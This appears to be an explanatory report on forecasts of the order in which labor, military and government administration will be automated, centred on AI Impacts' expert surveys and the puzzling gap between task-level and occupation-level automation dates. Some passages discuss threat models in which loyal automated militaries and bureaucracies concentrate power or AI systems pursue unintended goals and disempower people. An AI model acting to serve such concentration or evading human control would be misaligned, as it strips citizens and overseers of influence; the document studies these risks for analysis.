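# Forecasts of the order in which labor, the military and government administration will be automated

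## What is being forecast, and why the order matters

Forecasts of automation estimate when machines will take over work that people do now. Most concern paid work in the economy, some concern soldiers and staff officers, and fewer concern civil servants. Different experts have usually answered different questions about each area, so anyone who wants to know which will be automated first has to infer it from dates collected for other purposes.

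One job from each domain can serve as an example. A claims clerk at an insurance firm reads an accident report, checks it against the policy and decides what the firm pays. A drone pilot flies an aircraft remotely, watches its video feed and may release a weapon. A benefits officer in a government agency reads an application for disability support, asks for missing documents and grants or refuses the claim. The clerk and the benefits officer do similar work, so a program good enough for one is probably close to good enough for the other. But the firm can buy that program next month, while the agency may have to wait for a change in the law. The pilot's job has little in common with either, and a general choosing between a human and a machine pilot will mostly care about which one wins in combat.

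Each job stands for a wider domain. Labor automation covers the whole economy. Military automation includes aiming weapons, supply and planning. Administrative automation includes processing claims, drafting, deciding and enforcing.

### What a date can refer to

A forecast that machines will take over the claims clerk's job in 2035 could mean that they will be able to do the work by then, whether or not any insurer uses them. Surveys of AI researchers mostly ask about this ability, called *feasibility*. In one such survey, cw.no reported, a task counted as feasible once a top AI lab could implement it within a year. The two broad milestones in these surveys also concern feasibility. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) is reached when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Full automation of labor (FAOL) is reached when someone could build machines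 to do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. Researchers have predicted that FAOL will come decades after HLMI.

The date could also refer to *adoption*, when insurers will actually use machines to do the work. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) illustrates the difference with the historian Alex Roland's image of technology opening a door and people deciding whether to walk through it. People can take a long time to adopt a technology after it becomes available.

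Another date to forecast is when people lose their *leverage*, so that refusing to work no longer makes a difference. People have leverage when an economy, an army or a government needs their work, and they lose it when the work can be done without them. That can happen before machines fully replace them. If machines could fly every mission tomorrow, the remaining drone pilots would have little leverage even while they still sat at the controls. Officials can also keep their jobs but lose influence. *The Chancellor Trap* (2026) compares an official who signs what a language model has drafted to a Ming emperor marking his secretaries' drafts in vermilion. Rejecting a draft means working out an alternative from scratch, so the drafter mostly decides. But relying on machines does not by itself make people powerless. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) reserves the term "permanent disempowerment"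 for cases where people have lost both their influence and any realistic means of getting it back.

The date that matters most for politics is when people lose their leverage, but forecasters rarely ask about it. The dates when automation becomes feasible or is adopted are at best proxies for it.

### Why anyone asks about the order

The main reason the order matters comes from *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), which argues that states serve their citizens as well as they do partly because citizens have explicit control, such as voting, and partly because states have needed people as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Even a totalitarian government needs people to staff its security forces, and they can refuse an order or stand aside during a coup. Officials also have some discretion in how they apply the law. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence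 may do more than elections to keep states tied to human interests, and that people overlook it because they have never seen a state without it.

The closest comparison to such a state is the rentier state, which lives on oil or similar income. Its government taxes citizens little, faces fewer demands from them, and can use the income to keep the elite and the military loyal. A state living on taxes from AI companies would be in a similar position. If its police, soldiers and clerks were also automated, it would need its citizens for very little.

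*Tearing at the Seams?* (von Knebel, 2026) reviews the literature on why elites agreed to share power. Most of Europe's universal suffrage laws date from around major wars, when rulers needed mass armies and offered political rights in return. Taxpayers who funded the wars also wanted the vote, and industrialists came to depend on educated workers. The review finds less support for the idea that elites gave way because they feared an armed populace. The evidence consists of correlations and case histories, and it can't show that rights would disappear once elites no longer needed these groups. It does suggest that soldiers, taxpayers and skilled workers each had bargaining power.

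The order matters under Kulveit and colleagues' argument, although they do not rank the domains. If machines replaced claims clerks in the 2030s but drone pilots and benefits officers only in the 2050s, the government would still depend for some twenty years on soldiers and officials, many of whom would have unemployed clerks in the family. They could refuse orders, for example to break up a demonstration. If machines took over all three domains within a couple of years, nobody would be left whose refusal could hinder the government. Slides from the research company NSI (2020) attribute the threat to democracy to the combination of industrial and military automation, because ordinary people are then no longer essential to production or defense.

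It also matters which sector is automated last. If the military is automated first, workers can still strike, but the government can send machines against them. *Democracy Dies With The Rifleman* raises the possibility that robot soldiers will follow orders that human soldiers would balk at, and *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) lists loyal automated militaries and bureaucracies among the ways power could end up in very few hands. Refusal has also mattered between states. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) credits human control with averting nuclear war and asks whether military AI can leave room for such disobedience. If the economy is automated first, soldiers can still refuse orders, but the tax base has already shifted from people to machines. Von Knebel considers large-scale labor automation, with the inequality it may bring,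 the greatest threat to democracy, and gives military automation a contributing role. On that ranking, a long delay in automating the military would protect democracy less than it first appears to.

A lag is better thought of as time to act than as lasting protection. Kulveit and colleagues accept that humans may lose influence over the economy, culture and the state at different rates, but they expect whoever gains power in one to use it on the others. For example, a company that has grown rich on automated labor can lobby for an automated ministry. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes how competition pushes both firms and militaries to hand more over to AI, because a rival that did so would outmatch them. *Position* (2026) proposes that governments enact a tax on AI output before they lose their reason to do so.

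### Other sources of influence

People also have influence that does not come from their work, because they vote, have legal rights and, in some cases, own property. The best statement of this doubt is *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on the paper *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). Wages may vanish, the notes argue, but by default the income from machines goes to their owners, who are human. If AI systems earned wages, governments could tax those wages at more than half. People who hold formal power over a state would keep it. The notes conclude that, unless AI systems pursue goals nobody intended, a few people will likely end up with nearly all the power, which is bad but is not the disempowerment of everyone. In a comment under a forum posting of the paper, Matthew Barnett pointed to retirees, who live comfortably on savings, investments and welfare without working.

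The retiree comparison seems weak because retirees live in societies where their children still work, pay taxes and staff the courts. David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, made roughly this reply in an interview with Robert Wiblin. He said that owners who produce nothing and decide nothing may find that nobody respects their property rights in practice, much as kings who owned everything on paper became figureheads, though he added that this is not a foregone conclusion. Kulveit and colleagues also see a problem with redistribution, because citizens who live on state payments depend on a state that no longer depends on them.

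The point about concentration is harder to answer, and some owners and office-holders would probably keep their power. But the question of order still matters for most people, because their main asset is their work. According to the notes, the argument is much more convincing as an account of how most people, though not all, lose influence.

Jedlička raises a different objection, that accounts of gradual disempowerment include the feedback that makes matters worse but leave out the feedback that would slow the process, such as organized opposition. If he is right, the order of automation may matter even more than the original argument implies, because early job losses among clerks would alert pilots and officials while they still have leverage.

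### The instruments

Surveys of researchers ask many specialists the same questions, usually once. In the 2016 survey behind *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, researchers expected AI to outperform people at driving a truck by 2027, at retail work by 2031 and at surgery by 2053. These answers give an order from a single group of people, but only for when AI will be able to do each task. The researchers' knowledge of machine learning doesn't tell them how quickly organizations such as government ministries will buy the software.

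Expert panels survey the same people repeatedly. In a Delphi survey, the organizers show participants the group's answers and then repeat the questions. Japan's science-policy institute has run one roughly every five years since 1971, and about 5,300 experts took part in 2019, according to NISTEP (2024). Yokoo and Koshiba, in *The 10th Science and Technology Foresight*, found that repeating the questions brings answers closer together, especially on timing. For about a fifth of the topics, the expected date also became two or three years later. This agreement is not evidence of accuracy, since participants may be moving toward the group's answers. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) asks AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people whose forecasts in earlier tournaments were unusually accurate) a new set of questions in each wave.

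Prediction platforms let anyone make and revise forecasts, and score them once the answer is known. Metaculus' *Labor Automation Forecasting Hub* shows median forecasts for the change in overall US employment of +1% for 2027, −0.5% for 2030 and −4% for 2035. Employment is closer to a measure of adoption than of feasibility, although it can hold up while machines take over much of the work. Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz (2022) report that crowdsourced forecasts inside the US intelligence community were more accurate than traditional analysis, and that finished intelligence reports cited them about twice a year.

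Economic models show what follows from an assumed pace of automation. Kulveit and colleagues draw on simulations by Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh in which the share of tasks left to people falls to zero within a fixed time. Wages rise at first, then collapse before automation is complete. The modeler chooses the end date, so the model is not evidence for it. But the model does suggest that workers could lose their bargaining power while some of their tasks still need a human.

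Written scenarios, of which *AI 2027* is the best known, describe one possible course of events month by month or year by year. They are useful for showing how one event might lead to another, such as a war scare leading an army to automate sooner, but they need not include an estimate of how likely the events are. In a war game, people play governments or commanders and react to events that the organizers set. Their choices can show who would hand a decision to a machine under pressure, but not when the machine will exist, because the organizers also set that date.

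### Reading a probability curve

Many forecasts take the form of a cumulative curve, which gives for each year the chance that the event has happened by then. For example, *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026), which covers the ninth wave of LEAP, reports forecasts of when the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds. The median expert gave 25% by 2028, 50% by 2030 and 75% by 2034. The median year is therefore 2030, but the curve leaves a 25% chance that the restriction comes after 2034 or never.

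"Median" also refers here to the median expert's forecast, which is the middle answer when the organizers rank everyone's answers. A different person may give that answer for each question. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, found that about half of the variation in expert forecasts came from each person's own uncertainty and half from disagreement between people.

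Two curves do not settle which event comes first. Take some invented numbers, with four equally likely years for each job:

| Chance that machines have taken over by then | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claims clerk | 2030 | 2034 | 2040 | 2055 |
| Benefits officer | 2032 | 2038 | 2045 | 2060 |

The median is 2034 for the clerk and 2038 for the officer, but the probability that the clerk's work is automated first depends on how the two dates are related. If they are independent, there are sixteen equally likely pairs of years, and the clerk comes first in ten of them, or 62.5%. If both dates depend on general progress in AI, so that an early year for one always comes with an early year for the other, the clerk comes first every time, by two to five years. If early automation in firms provokes laws that keep machines out of government offices, an early year for the clerk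 may come with a late one for the officer. When the years are paired in reverse order, the clerk comes first only half the time. The forecast curve for each job is the same in all three cases, so learning the order requires asking forecasters about it directly, or at least asking how the two dates are related.

### Whether anyone asks the same people about all three

A search found no survey, panel or platform that asks the same respondents about all three domains. The closest is LEAP, for which the Forecasting Research Institute lists recent waves on robotics, the economic effects of AI, and security and geopolitics, but none on public administration. NISTEP's latest Delphi survey has eight fields, including one for AI and services and one for social issues, but none for defense. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) surveyed more than 100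 national-security practitioners on warfare, intelligence, cybersecurity and the arrival of general AI, but had no section on civilian jobs or the civil service. An older military forecast, *Forecasting the Future Impact of Emerging Technologies on International Stability*, used 30 experts' judgments of twelve technologies in the United States, Russia and China up to 2040.

Comparing the domains therefore means comparing different groups' answers. If economists' date for automating claims clerks is ten years earlier than military officers' date for automating drone pilots, some of the gap may come from the choice of experts, or from one group forecasting adoption and the other feasibility. Agreement between forecasts can also mislead. The Special Competitive Studies Project's *Exploring the Future Operating Environment 2035-50* (2024), a defense paper, takes its dates for general AI from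 crowd and expert forecasts, so its timetable may match a civilian one only because both used the same numbers.

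## When AI researchers expect machines to match people at all tasks and in all occupations

The Expert Survey on Progress in AI is the longest-running survey on when machines could do all human work. AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has run it four times since 2016. Its two broadest milestones are high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and full automation of labor (FAOL). The survey has no separate questions about when armies or government offices will be automated, but FAOL covers every occupation, including claims clerks, drone pilots and benefits officers. The respondents' forecasts therefore imply that machines should be able to do military and government administrative jobs by the FAOL date at the latest.

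### Who answered

AI Impacts surveys researchers who have recently published at leading AI venues. In 2016 and 2022 it drew them from two machine-learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, and in 2023 it added three more conferences and a journal. The 2016 round had 352 respondents, according to AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. In 2022 AI Impacts contacted about 4,271 people and 738 (17%) responded. For 2023, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports 2,778 responses from 18,459 working email addresses (15%). According to Portfolio, a Hungarian business news site, the team sent 19,874 invitations for the 2024 round, received 2,052 responses (10%) and analyzed 1,580 of them after removing those from people it had invited by mistake.

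With response rates this low, the results could be misleading if the people who ignored the invitation hold different views. To limit this in 2023, the team paid respondents $50, after a trial in which payment raised the response rate, and described the topic in the invitation only as the future of AI progress. Grace and colleagues also looked up public information on 369 people who responded and 589 who did not. The largest difference was that people working in industry were only 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents. Highly cited researchers also responded less often, but citation counts had no significant effect on the dates people gave for HLMI. However, respondents with an undergraduate degree from Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than the rest. Only 7.6% of respondents had thought "a great deal" about when something like HLMI would arrive, so enthusiasts did not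 dominate the sample.

### The two questions

Both milestones require machines to be better and cheaper than human workers. The FAOL question applies this standard to a single occupation, then has respondents estimate when machines will meet it in every occupation. Both questions include the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption."

Both also exclude anything for which being human is itself an advantage, such as being accepted as a jury member. This exclusion matters more for government than for most of the economy. A respondent could reasonably count a benefits officer's job as automatable even if the law requires a human to approve disability claims. A FAOL date is therefore not a forecast of when a government could legally do without its officials.

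Only the HLMI question includes the assumption that science continues without major disruption. The people who answered about FAOL also first gave dates for when the jobs of truck driver, retail salesperson, surgeon and AI researcher would become automatable. They then named an occupation that they thought would be among the last to become automatable and gave a date for that too.

The survey randomly assigned people to one question or the other. In 2023, 1,714 respondents answered about HLMI and 774 about FAOL. Because assignment was random, a large difference between the two dates is unlikely to come from the kind of people in each group. Each person answered only one of the questions, so nobody had to reconcile a forecast for HLMI with one for FAOL.

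Respondents were told to consider feasibility, so FAOL does not require economic deployment. The survey therefore does not forecast how long the economy will take to adopt machines that can already do the work, a forecast that would be very useful for working out the order of automation. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) mistakenly describes FAOL as requiring deployment as well as capability. Some respondents may have made the same mistake, a possibility Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) raise in the preprint of *Thousands of AI Authors*.

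### The dates

The table shows when each round's combined forecast reaches a 10% and a 50% chance. A dash means that a search found no date.

| Round | HLMI, 10% | HLMI, 50% | FAOL, 10% | FAOL, 50% | Gap between the 50% dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | – | 2061 | before 2037 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2029 | 2060 | – | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2027 | 2047 | 2037 | 2116 | 69 years |
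| 2024 | – | 2042 | – | 2098 | 56 years |

The 50% dates for the first three rounds come from the 2025 journal paper, and those for 2024 come from Portfolio. Other accounts give 2138 instead of 2136 for FAOL in the 2016 survey, and 2059 instead of 2060 for HLMI in the 2022 survey. Grace and colleagues attribute the second discrepancy to small changes in their code and data cleaning. The table leaves out a 2019 survey by Baobao Zhang and colleagues because, as AI Impacts points out, it changed the definition of HLMI.

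The forecast date for HLMI barely changed between 2016 and 2022. It then moved 13 years earlier between August 2022 and October 2023, and another five years earlier by December 2024. The expected wait, counted from the year of each survey, fell from 45 years in 2016 to 18 years in 2024.

The FAOL date has been much less stable. It moved 28 years later between 2016 and 2022, then 48 years earlier, then another 18 years earlier. Real changes in opinion probably explain part of this, and Grace and colleagues found that the shift between 2022 and 2023 was statistically significant among the half of respondents they tested. But it is hard to name anything that happened between 2016 and 2022 that should have delayed the automation of all jobs by 28 years. The survey is not precise enough to support plans that depend on whether FAOL comes in 2098 or 2116.

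In every round, respondents have predicted that FAOL will come more than half a century after HLMI. This is strange, because a machine that could do every task should also be able to do every job, or nearly every job.

In 2023 the 10% dates for HLMI and FAOL were only ten years apart, compared with 69 years for the 50% dates. Counting from 2023, respondents gave HLMI four years and FAOL fourteen to reach a 10% chance, and 24 and 93 years to reach 50%. The proportional gap is therefore similar at both probabilities, with FAOL taking three and a half to four times as long as HLMI. If progress is fast, these forecasts imply about a decade between the milestones, which is much less time to prepare than the 50% dates suggest.

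### From three answers to one curve

Each date in the table comes from a curve that combines the answers of hundreds of people. Grace and colleagues built the 2023 curves as follows.

Every respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability. The survey asked half of them how many years it would take for the chance to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. It asked the other half how likely the milestone was within 10, 20 and 50 years. (For HLMI the last figure was 40 years, because of a mistake in an earlier round that the team kept for consistency.)

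The team then cleaned the data. It removed answers in which the probability fell over time, since an event can't be less likely to have happened by a later year than by an earlier one. If someone had entered 2033 instead of a number of years, the team changed it to 10. It recorded "never" as 100 million years.

Next, the team fitted a gamma distribution to each person's three points. This is a family of curves that start at zero today and rise towards 100%, often with a long tail to allow for late dates. The chance that the milestone has arrived within *t* years is

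F(t) = (1 / Γ(k)) × ∫₀^(t/θ) u^(k−1) e^(−u) du

where *k* sets the shape of the curve, θ stretches it over a longer or shorter period, and Γ(k) is a constant that makes the total 100%. Two adjustable numbers can't usually match three points exactly. Take an invented respondent who answers 10, 30 and 80 years for the 10%, 50% and 90% chances. A gamma curve with *k* = 1.5 that passes through 50% at 30 years reaches 90% at about 79 years, which is very close, but it reaches 10% at about 7 years instead of 10. The curve also has to approach 100% eventually, so it fits badly for somebody who thinks there is a 30% chance that the milestone will never be reached.

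Finally, the team averaged everyone's curves year by year:

F̄(t) = [F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + Fₙ(t)] / n

The 50% date is the year this average reaches 50%. Suppose three people put the chance of FAOL by 2060 at 90%, 40% and 5%, and by 2070 at 95%, 50% and 8%. The averages are 45% and 51%, so the combined 50% date falls just before 2070. One of the three considers FAOL almost certain by then, and another considers it very unlikely.

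Averaging gives skeptics a lot of influence over the later dates. If one person in five answered "never", the average could not exceed 80%, and it would reach 50% only once the other four-fifths put the chance at 62.5% on average. People who expect the milestone soon have a similar influence on the early dates. For FAOL, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* gives the median answers from 2016 as 50, 100 and 200 years for the 10%, 50% and 90% chances, or 2066, 2116 and 2216. The averaged curve reaches 50% in 2136, twenty years after the median answer, but it reaches 10% before 2037, about thirty years before the median answer. This comparison is rough because the medians come only from people who were giving years for fixed probabilities. The 10% chance of FAOL by 2037 may well be the average of a small group who think FAOL quite likely by then and a much larger group who give it almost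 no chance, so it should not be read as the view of a typical researcher.

The form of the question also makes a large difference. In 2023, respondents who were given probabilities and asked for years put a 50% chance of HLMI in 2040, while those who were given years and asked for probabilities put it in 2057. The published date of 2047 gives both groups equal weight. The 17-year difference between the groups is larger than the 13-year shift between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, although Grace and colleagues note that even the later 2023 date was earlier than the combined forecast of 2022. They don't know which form is more accurate. According to *Reanalyzing the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, Tom Adamczewski has since reanalyzed the 2023 answers and published code that anyone can use to try other methods.

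The survey also produced an indirect forecast for human-level AI. Respondents estimated how much of the distance to human ability their own area of AI had covered since they started working in it. Projecting that pace forward gave a median of 19 more years, which is fairly close to the 24 years for HLMI and far below the 93 years for FAOL. This mildly supports the earlier date, though a researcher's own area is usually much narrower than "every task".

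### Single occupations

The four named occupations can be ranked within the economy because the same group of people gave dates for all of them. In 2023, the truck driver and the retail salesperson came first, with a 50% chance of automation by about the mid-2030s at the latest. The surgeon and the AI researcher came much later. Grace and colleagues report that the dates for the driver, the salesperson and the surgeon were later in 2023 than in 2016, while the date for the AI researcher was earlier. The surgeon's date was 2053 in the 2016 survey, so its later date in 2023 fell after the year in which the other respondents expected machines to do every task better than people.

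The late date for AI researchers matters because some scenarios assume that AI research will be among the first jobs machines take over. Respondents gave earlier dates when the survey asked about parts of the job. In 2023 they expected it to take 12 years before AI could replicate a published machine-learning study, and 19 before it could carry out and write up a good one. Interviewees in *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) described a similar progression, in which AI first speeds up programming, then handles parts of a project, and later runs whole research cycles alone. The date for the whole occupation marks the end of that process, so AI could be doing most of the research well before then.

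Respondents also seem to think that their own kind of work will be automated late. When asked to name an occupation likely to be among the last to become automatable, they most often gave answers in computer and mathematical work (91), followed by the sciences (77). Healthcare practitioners had 56 answers and managers 49. Respondents may be right, since they know the difficult parts of their own job, but they probably know much less about those of other jobs, such as truck driving.

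The four named occupations do not include soldiers or civil servants, and none of the 39 narrower tasks in the questionnaire is specifically military or governmental, but a few are similar to such work. One is to handle telephone banking as well as a human operator, including unusual requests, without annoying customers more than the operator would. Respondents gave this at least a 50% chance of being feasible by 2033, and it is much like what claims clerks and benefits officers do when somebody calls about a missing document. The date for truck drivers has some bearing on military supply, although military drivers may come under fire and most truck drivers do not. Respondents expected AI to need until about 2040 to install the electrical wiring in a new house, which suggests that they would also give a late date for the work of a soldier who has to search an unfamiliar building.

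These comparisons suggest that routine office work would be automated first, in both firms and government agencies, and physical work in unpredictable places later. They are weak evidence, partly because the survey's standard for occupations, that machines do the work better and more cheaply than people, was not applied to the narrower tasks. None of the tasks involves deciding whether to fire a weapon or deny someone a benefit.

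In the 2023 survey, 73% of respondents said that authoritarian rulers using AI to control their populations deserved substantial or extreme concern over the next thirty years. Many of them therefore think that governments will use AI, but the survey had no question about when.

### How current the latest round is

Researchers answered the latest round in December 2024, but AI Impacts published it only in September 2026. Until then, other authors had to rely on the 2023 figures. Early in 2026, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* still gave 2047 as the HLMI date from the most recent large survey. The new figures are better, but they were already more than 18 months old when they came out. The HLMI date had moved by 13 years and then by five in less time, so opinion may well have moved again. The dates of 2042 and 2098 are best treated as what publishing researchers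 thought at the end of 2024.

Portfolio reports that, according to the survey team, the sample probably also underrepresents researchers at the leading AI companies, because these companies publish less and less at the venues from which the team takes its invitation list. The companies' staff see new models first, so they may have better information about what machines will soon be able to do. They also have money and reputations invested in rapid progress, which could make their forecasts too early. Including more of them would probably make the forecast HLMI date earlier, but nobody knows by how much.

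It could also change the order of the occupations. The AI researcher is one of the survey's two late occupations, and staff at these companies can see how much of their own work AI is taking over. If they gave the AI researcher an earlier date than academics do, that job could move ahead of the surgeon, or even the truck driver.

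## Why the dates for tasks and occupations differ, and whether they imply an order

In the 2023 survey, researchers put FAOL 69 years after HLMI, which is puzzling. Occupations consist of tasks, and some tasks that people can do aren't part of any occupation, so FAOL should come at the same time as HLMI or somewhat earlier.

Taken literally, the dates mean that researchers expect machines to outperform people at every task two or three generations before they can do every occupation. The blogger thezvi, in *AI Impacts Survey*, asked whether researchers really expect people to have such AI and then "effectively sit on that for several generations". Grace and colleagues do not know what causes the gap. Portfolio reports that the survey team could not fully explain the 56-year gap in the 2024 round either, although it thinks differences in the definitions and questions may contribute.

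If the gap between the dates for tasks and occupations is real, people could keep their jobs, and some of their leverage, long after machines can do every separate task in those jobs. If the gap comes from the wording, the two dates are conflicting forecasts of the same event and imply no order.

### The answers before averaging

The gap could simply come from how the survey team combined hundreds of answers into one curve. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, examined how much the 2023 results depend on such choices and published the median answers before any processing. The first three rows of the table come from respondents who gave years for fixed probabilities, and the last three from respondents who gave probabilities for fixed years.

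| Median answer in 2023 | HLMI | FAOL |
|---|---|---|
| Years until a 10% chance | 5 | 40 |
| Years until a 50% chance | 20 | 70 |
| Years until a 90% chance | 50 | 100 |
| Chance within 10 years | 10% | 0% |
| Chance within 20 years | 30% | 2% |
| Chance within 40 years (HLMI) or 50 years (FAOL) | 50% | 10% |

FAOL is far later in both halves of the table, so the gap does not depend on whether the survey asked for years or for probabilities. Curve-fitting does not explain the gap either. When Adamczewski used curves that pass through all three of a person's answers, the combined results hardly changed, although the team's gamma curves fit some people's answers badly. For example, one respondent thought the event 90% likely within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%.

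Averaging narrows the gap between the 10% dates from 35 years in the median answers to ten years on the combined curves.

A few careless readers can't have produced the gap. Among people who gave years, at least 85% gave HLMI at least a 50% chance of arriving within 50 years, while at most half said the same of FAOL. The survey assigned people to the two questions at random, which allows a rough calculation. Suppose a share *x* of the FAOL group answered as they would have about HLMI. About 85% of these people would have said 50 years or less, so 0.85*x* is at most 0.5 and *x* is at most 59%. At least two in five must therefore have given FAOL a later date than they would have given HLMI.

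Adamczewski also found that opinion on FAOL splits into two clusters. For a year such as 2080 or 2100, one large group's answers imply a chance near zero and another's imply a chance near 100%. HLMI answers also vary widely, but they don't form two clusters. The split on FAOL could reflect a real disagreement about the future or two ways of understanding the question.

### Possible explanations

Respondents may have no settled forecast and may simply imagine different things when asked about "tasks" and "occupations". Grace and colleagues note that if HLMI and FAOL refer to the same event, the gap would seem to be an effect of wording. Another wording change in the survey, asking for probabilities instead of years, doubled the expected wait for HLMI. But the expected wait for FAOL is almost four times the wait for HLMI, a much larger difference. Respondents' unsettled opinions probably make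 the gap possible, but something about the word "occupation" must also lead them to give later dates.

One possible explanation is that people think of a task as something small and well specified, such as checking a claim against a policy. A clerk may also notice that the policy no longer makes sense and persuade a manager to change it. That is part of the job, but few people would list it as a task. On this reading, respondents expect machines to do each piece of work long before they can do a whole job. Their forecasts for AI research fit this explanation well, since they expected AI to produce a good study long before it could do everything an AI researcher does.

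A lack of capable robots is unlikely to explain much of the gap between the dates for tasks and occupations. If the gap arose because respondents took "task" to mean mental work and "occupation" to include physical work, the occupations they expected to be automated last should mostly be manual ones. But they most often named computer, mathematical and scientific work, and they expected AI to be able to wire a new house before HLMI.

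Respondents may also have misread the final question as being about adoption. "Full automation of labor" sounds like something that happens in the economy, and the mistaken description in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* shows that even specialists can read it that way. But respondents probably weren't forecasting adoption throughout this part of the survey, because they gave truck drivers and retail salespeople a 50% chance of automation by about the mid-2030s, which would leave employers little time to replace them. The misreading would therefore have had to begin with the final question, the only one about "full automation of labor". That is possible, but it makes adoption a less convincing explanation for the whole gap.

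Since only the HLMI question ruled out major disruption to science, someone who expects a war or a collapse to halt research could give FAOL a later date without any inconsistency. It is possible to work out how much disruption this would take. According to Adamczewski's summary of the published curves, FAOL reaches a 20% chance in 2051. By then HLMI, on the assumption of no disruption, has a chance of more than 50%. If HLMI brings FAOL with it, then

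P(FAOL by 2051) ≥ P(no disruption by 2051) × P(HLMI by 2051, given no disruption)

The left side is 20% and the last term is at least 50%, so the chance of no disruption can be at most 40%. Respondents would have to think it at least 60% likely that something derails science by 2051. Their other answers are much less pessimistic. Portfolio reports that in the 2024 round, the average answer was an 18% chance that AI causes human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power, and the median was 10%. Wars and other disasters could add to this, but hardly enough to reach 60%.

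The FAOL group had also just given dates for single occupations, including one they thought would be among the last to be automated. Someone who has just written that mathematicians will be needed until 2100 can hardly answer that every occupation will be automatable by 2060. This exercise may have anchored people to later dates than they would otherwise have given, or it may equally have improved their forecasts by reminding them of hard cases. If it improved their forecasts, the HLMI date is the one to distrust. AI Impacts has published the anonymized answers, so anyone can check how closely each person's FAOL date follows their date for the last occupation, but a close match would fit both explanations and would not prove that the exercise caused the late dates.

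Finally, respondents may be reluctant to accept that every occupation will be automated, because that plainly includes their own, whereas "every task" sounds abstract. thezvi suspects that they chose not to think too hard about such a world and assumed that life would go on at its normal pace. A survey by the AI company Anthropic found something similar among the public. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports that 39% of US adults expect AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, but only 5% of US workers expect it to be able to do at least 80% of their own current work by then. Among Anthropic's staff the figures were 91% and just over half. People can consistently hold both views, since making a single discovery is very different from doing most of a job. Workers also know the awkward parts of their own jobs better than anyone, so their answers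 may reflect knowledge as much as reluctance.

AI Impacts could separate most of these explanations by changing the survey slightly for randomly chosen respondents:

| Change to the survey | Explanation it would test | Result if the explanation is right |
|---|---|---|
| Ask each person about HLMI and FAOL side by side | No settled forecast | The two dates move together |
| State that a whole job counts as a task | Narrow reading of "task" | HLMI moves later |
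| State that tasks include physical work | "Task" as mental work | HLMI moves later |
| Ask about adoption in a separate question | FAOL as adoption | FAOL moves earlier |
| Attach the no-disruption assumption to both questions | Fear of disruption | FAOL moves earlier |
| Leave out the questions on single occupations | Influence of hard examples | FAOL moves earlier |
| Ask about every occupation except the respondent's own | Reluctance | FAOL moves earlier |

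On present evidence, the narrow reading of "task" and the exercise with single occupations look like the most plausible explanations for the different dates, and they would reinforce each other. Fear of disruption looks like the weakest. If the narrow reading is right, the forecasts imply that machines will be able to do the specified parts of a job long before they can do the whole job. That order applies within each occupation, so it doesn't tell us whether clerks, pilots or benefits officers will be automated first.

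### Surveys that asked about shares of tasks

Two older surveys asked when machines would be able to do a large share of tasks, and the answers help show how closely respondents attend to definitions.

Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019), in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, surveyed people at three AI conferences in 2018 and received 164 complete responses. They asked about all the tasks that people are paid to do, and explained that a job is made up of such tasks, so AI might do half of a lawyer's tasks without replacing the lawyer. The median respondent thought that AI could already do 21.5% of these tasks at the level of a typical human, and that the share would reach 40% in five years and 60% in ten. The median forecast was a 50% chance that AI could do 90% of the tasks in 25 years, and the same chance that it could do 99% in 50 years.

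These respondents thus expected going from 90% to 99% to take as long as reaching 90%. A gap between HLMI and FAOL may therefore also arise because people who read "every task" think loosely of nearly all tasks, while people who have just been naming the last occupation to be automated think of the final 1%. That could explain a gap of a few decades, but not easily one of 69 years. Gruetzemacher and colleagues regarded the two questions in the 2016 survey as logically equivalent.

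A year later, Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (*Forecasting AI Progress*, 2022) asked researchers when machines would collectively be able to do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. The combined forecast of 289 researchers reached a 50% chance in 2060. This milestone is much easier than HLMI, which requires every task. Yet the 2016 survey's date for HLMI was almost the same, 2061, or 2058 when Zhang and colleagues reanalyzed the survey with their own method.

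The dates barely differed when different people answered about 90% and about every task, but they were 25 years apart when the same people answered about 90% and then about 99%. Respondents seem to notice how demanding a milestone is when they can compare it with another. Without a comparison, many may be giving a date for human-level AI in general, whatever the definition requires. This is a good reason to doubt that the HLMI date reflects careful thought about *every* task.

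Zhang and colleagues also found a contrary result when they asked the 2016 respondents again about the original, stricter HLMI. Among the 49 whose answers they could match, the date moved from 2062 to 2076, which is 16 years later than the main group's date for the easier milestone. But the shift in this small group was not statistically significant.

The two surveys give different dates even for similar questions. The answer to Gruetzemacher's question about 90% of tasks was 25 years, or 2043 if counted from 2018, which is 17 years before the date in Zhang's survey. Part of the difference probably comes from the choice of conferences, since one of the three in Gruetzemacher's survey was devoted to human-level AI and its attendees gave earlier dates.

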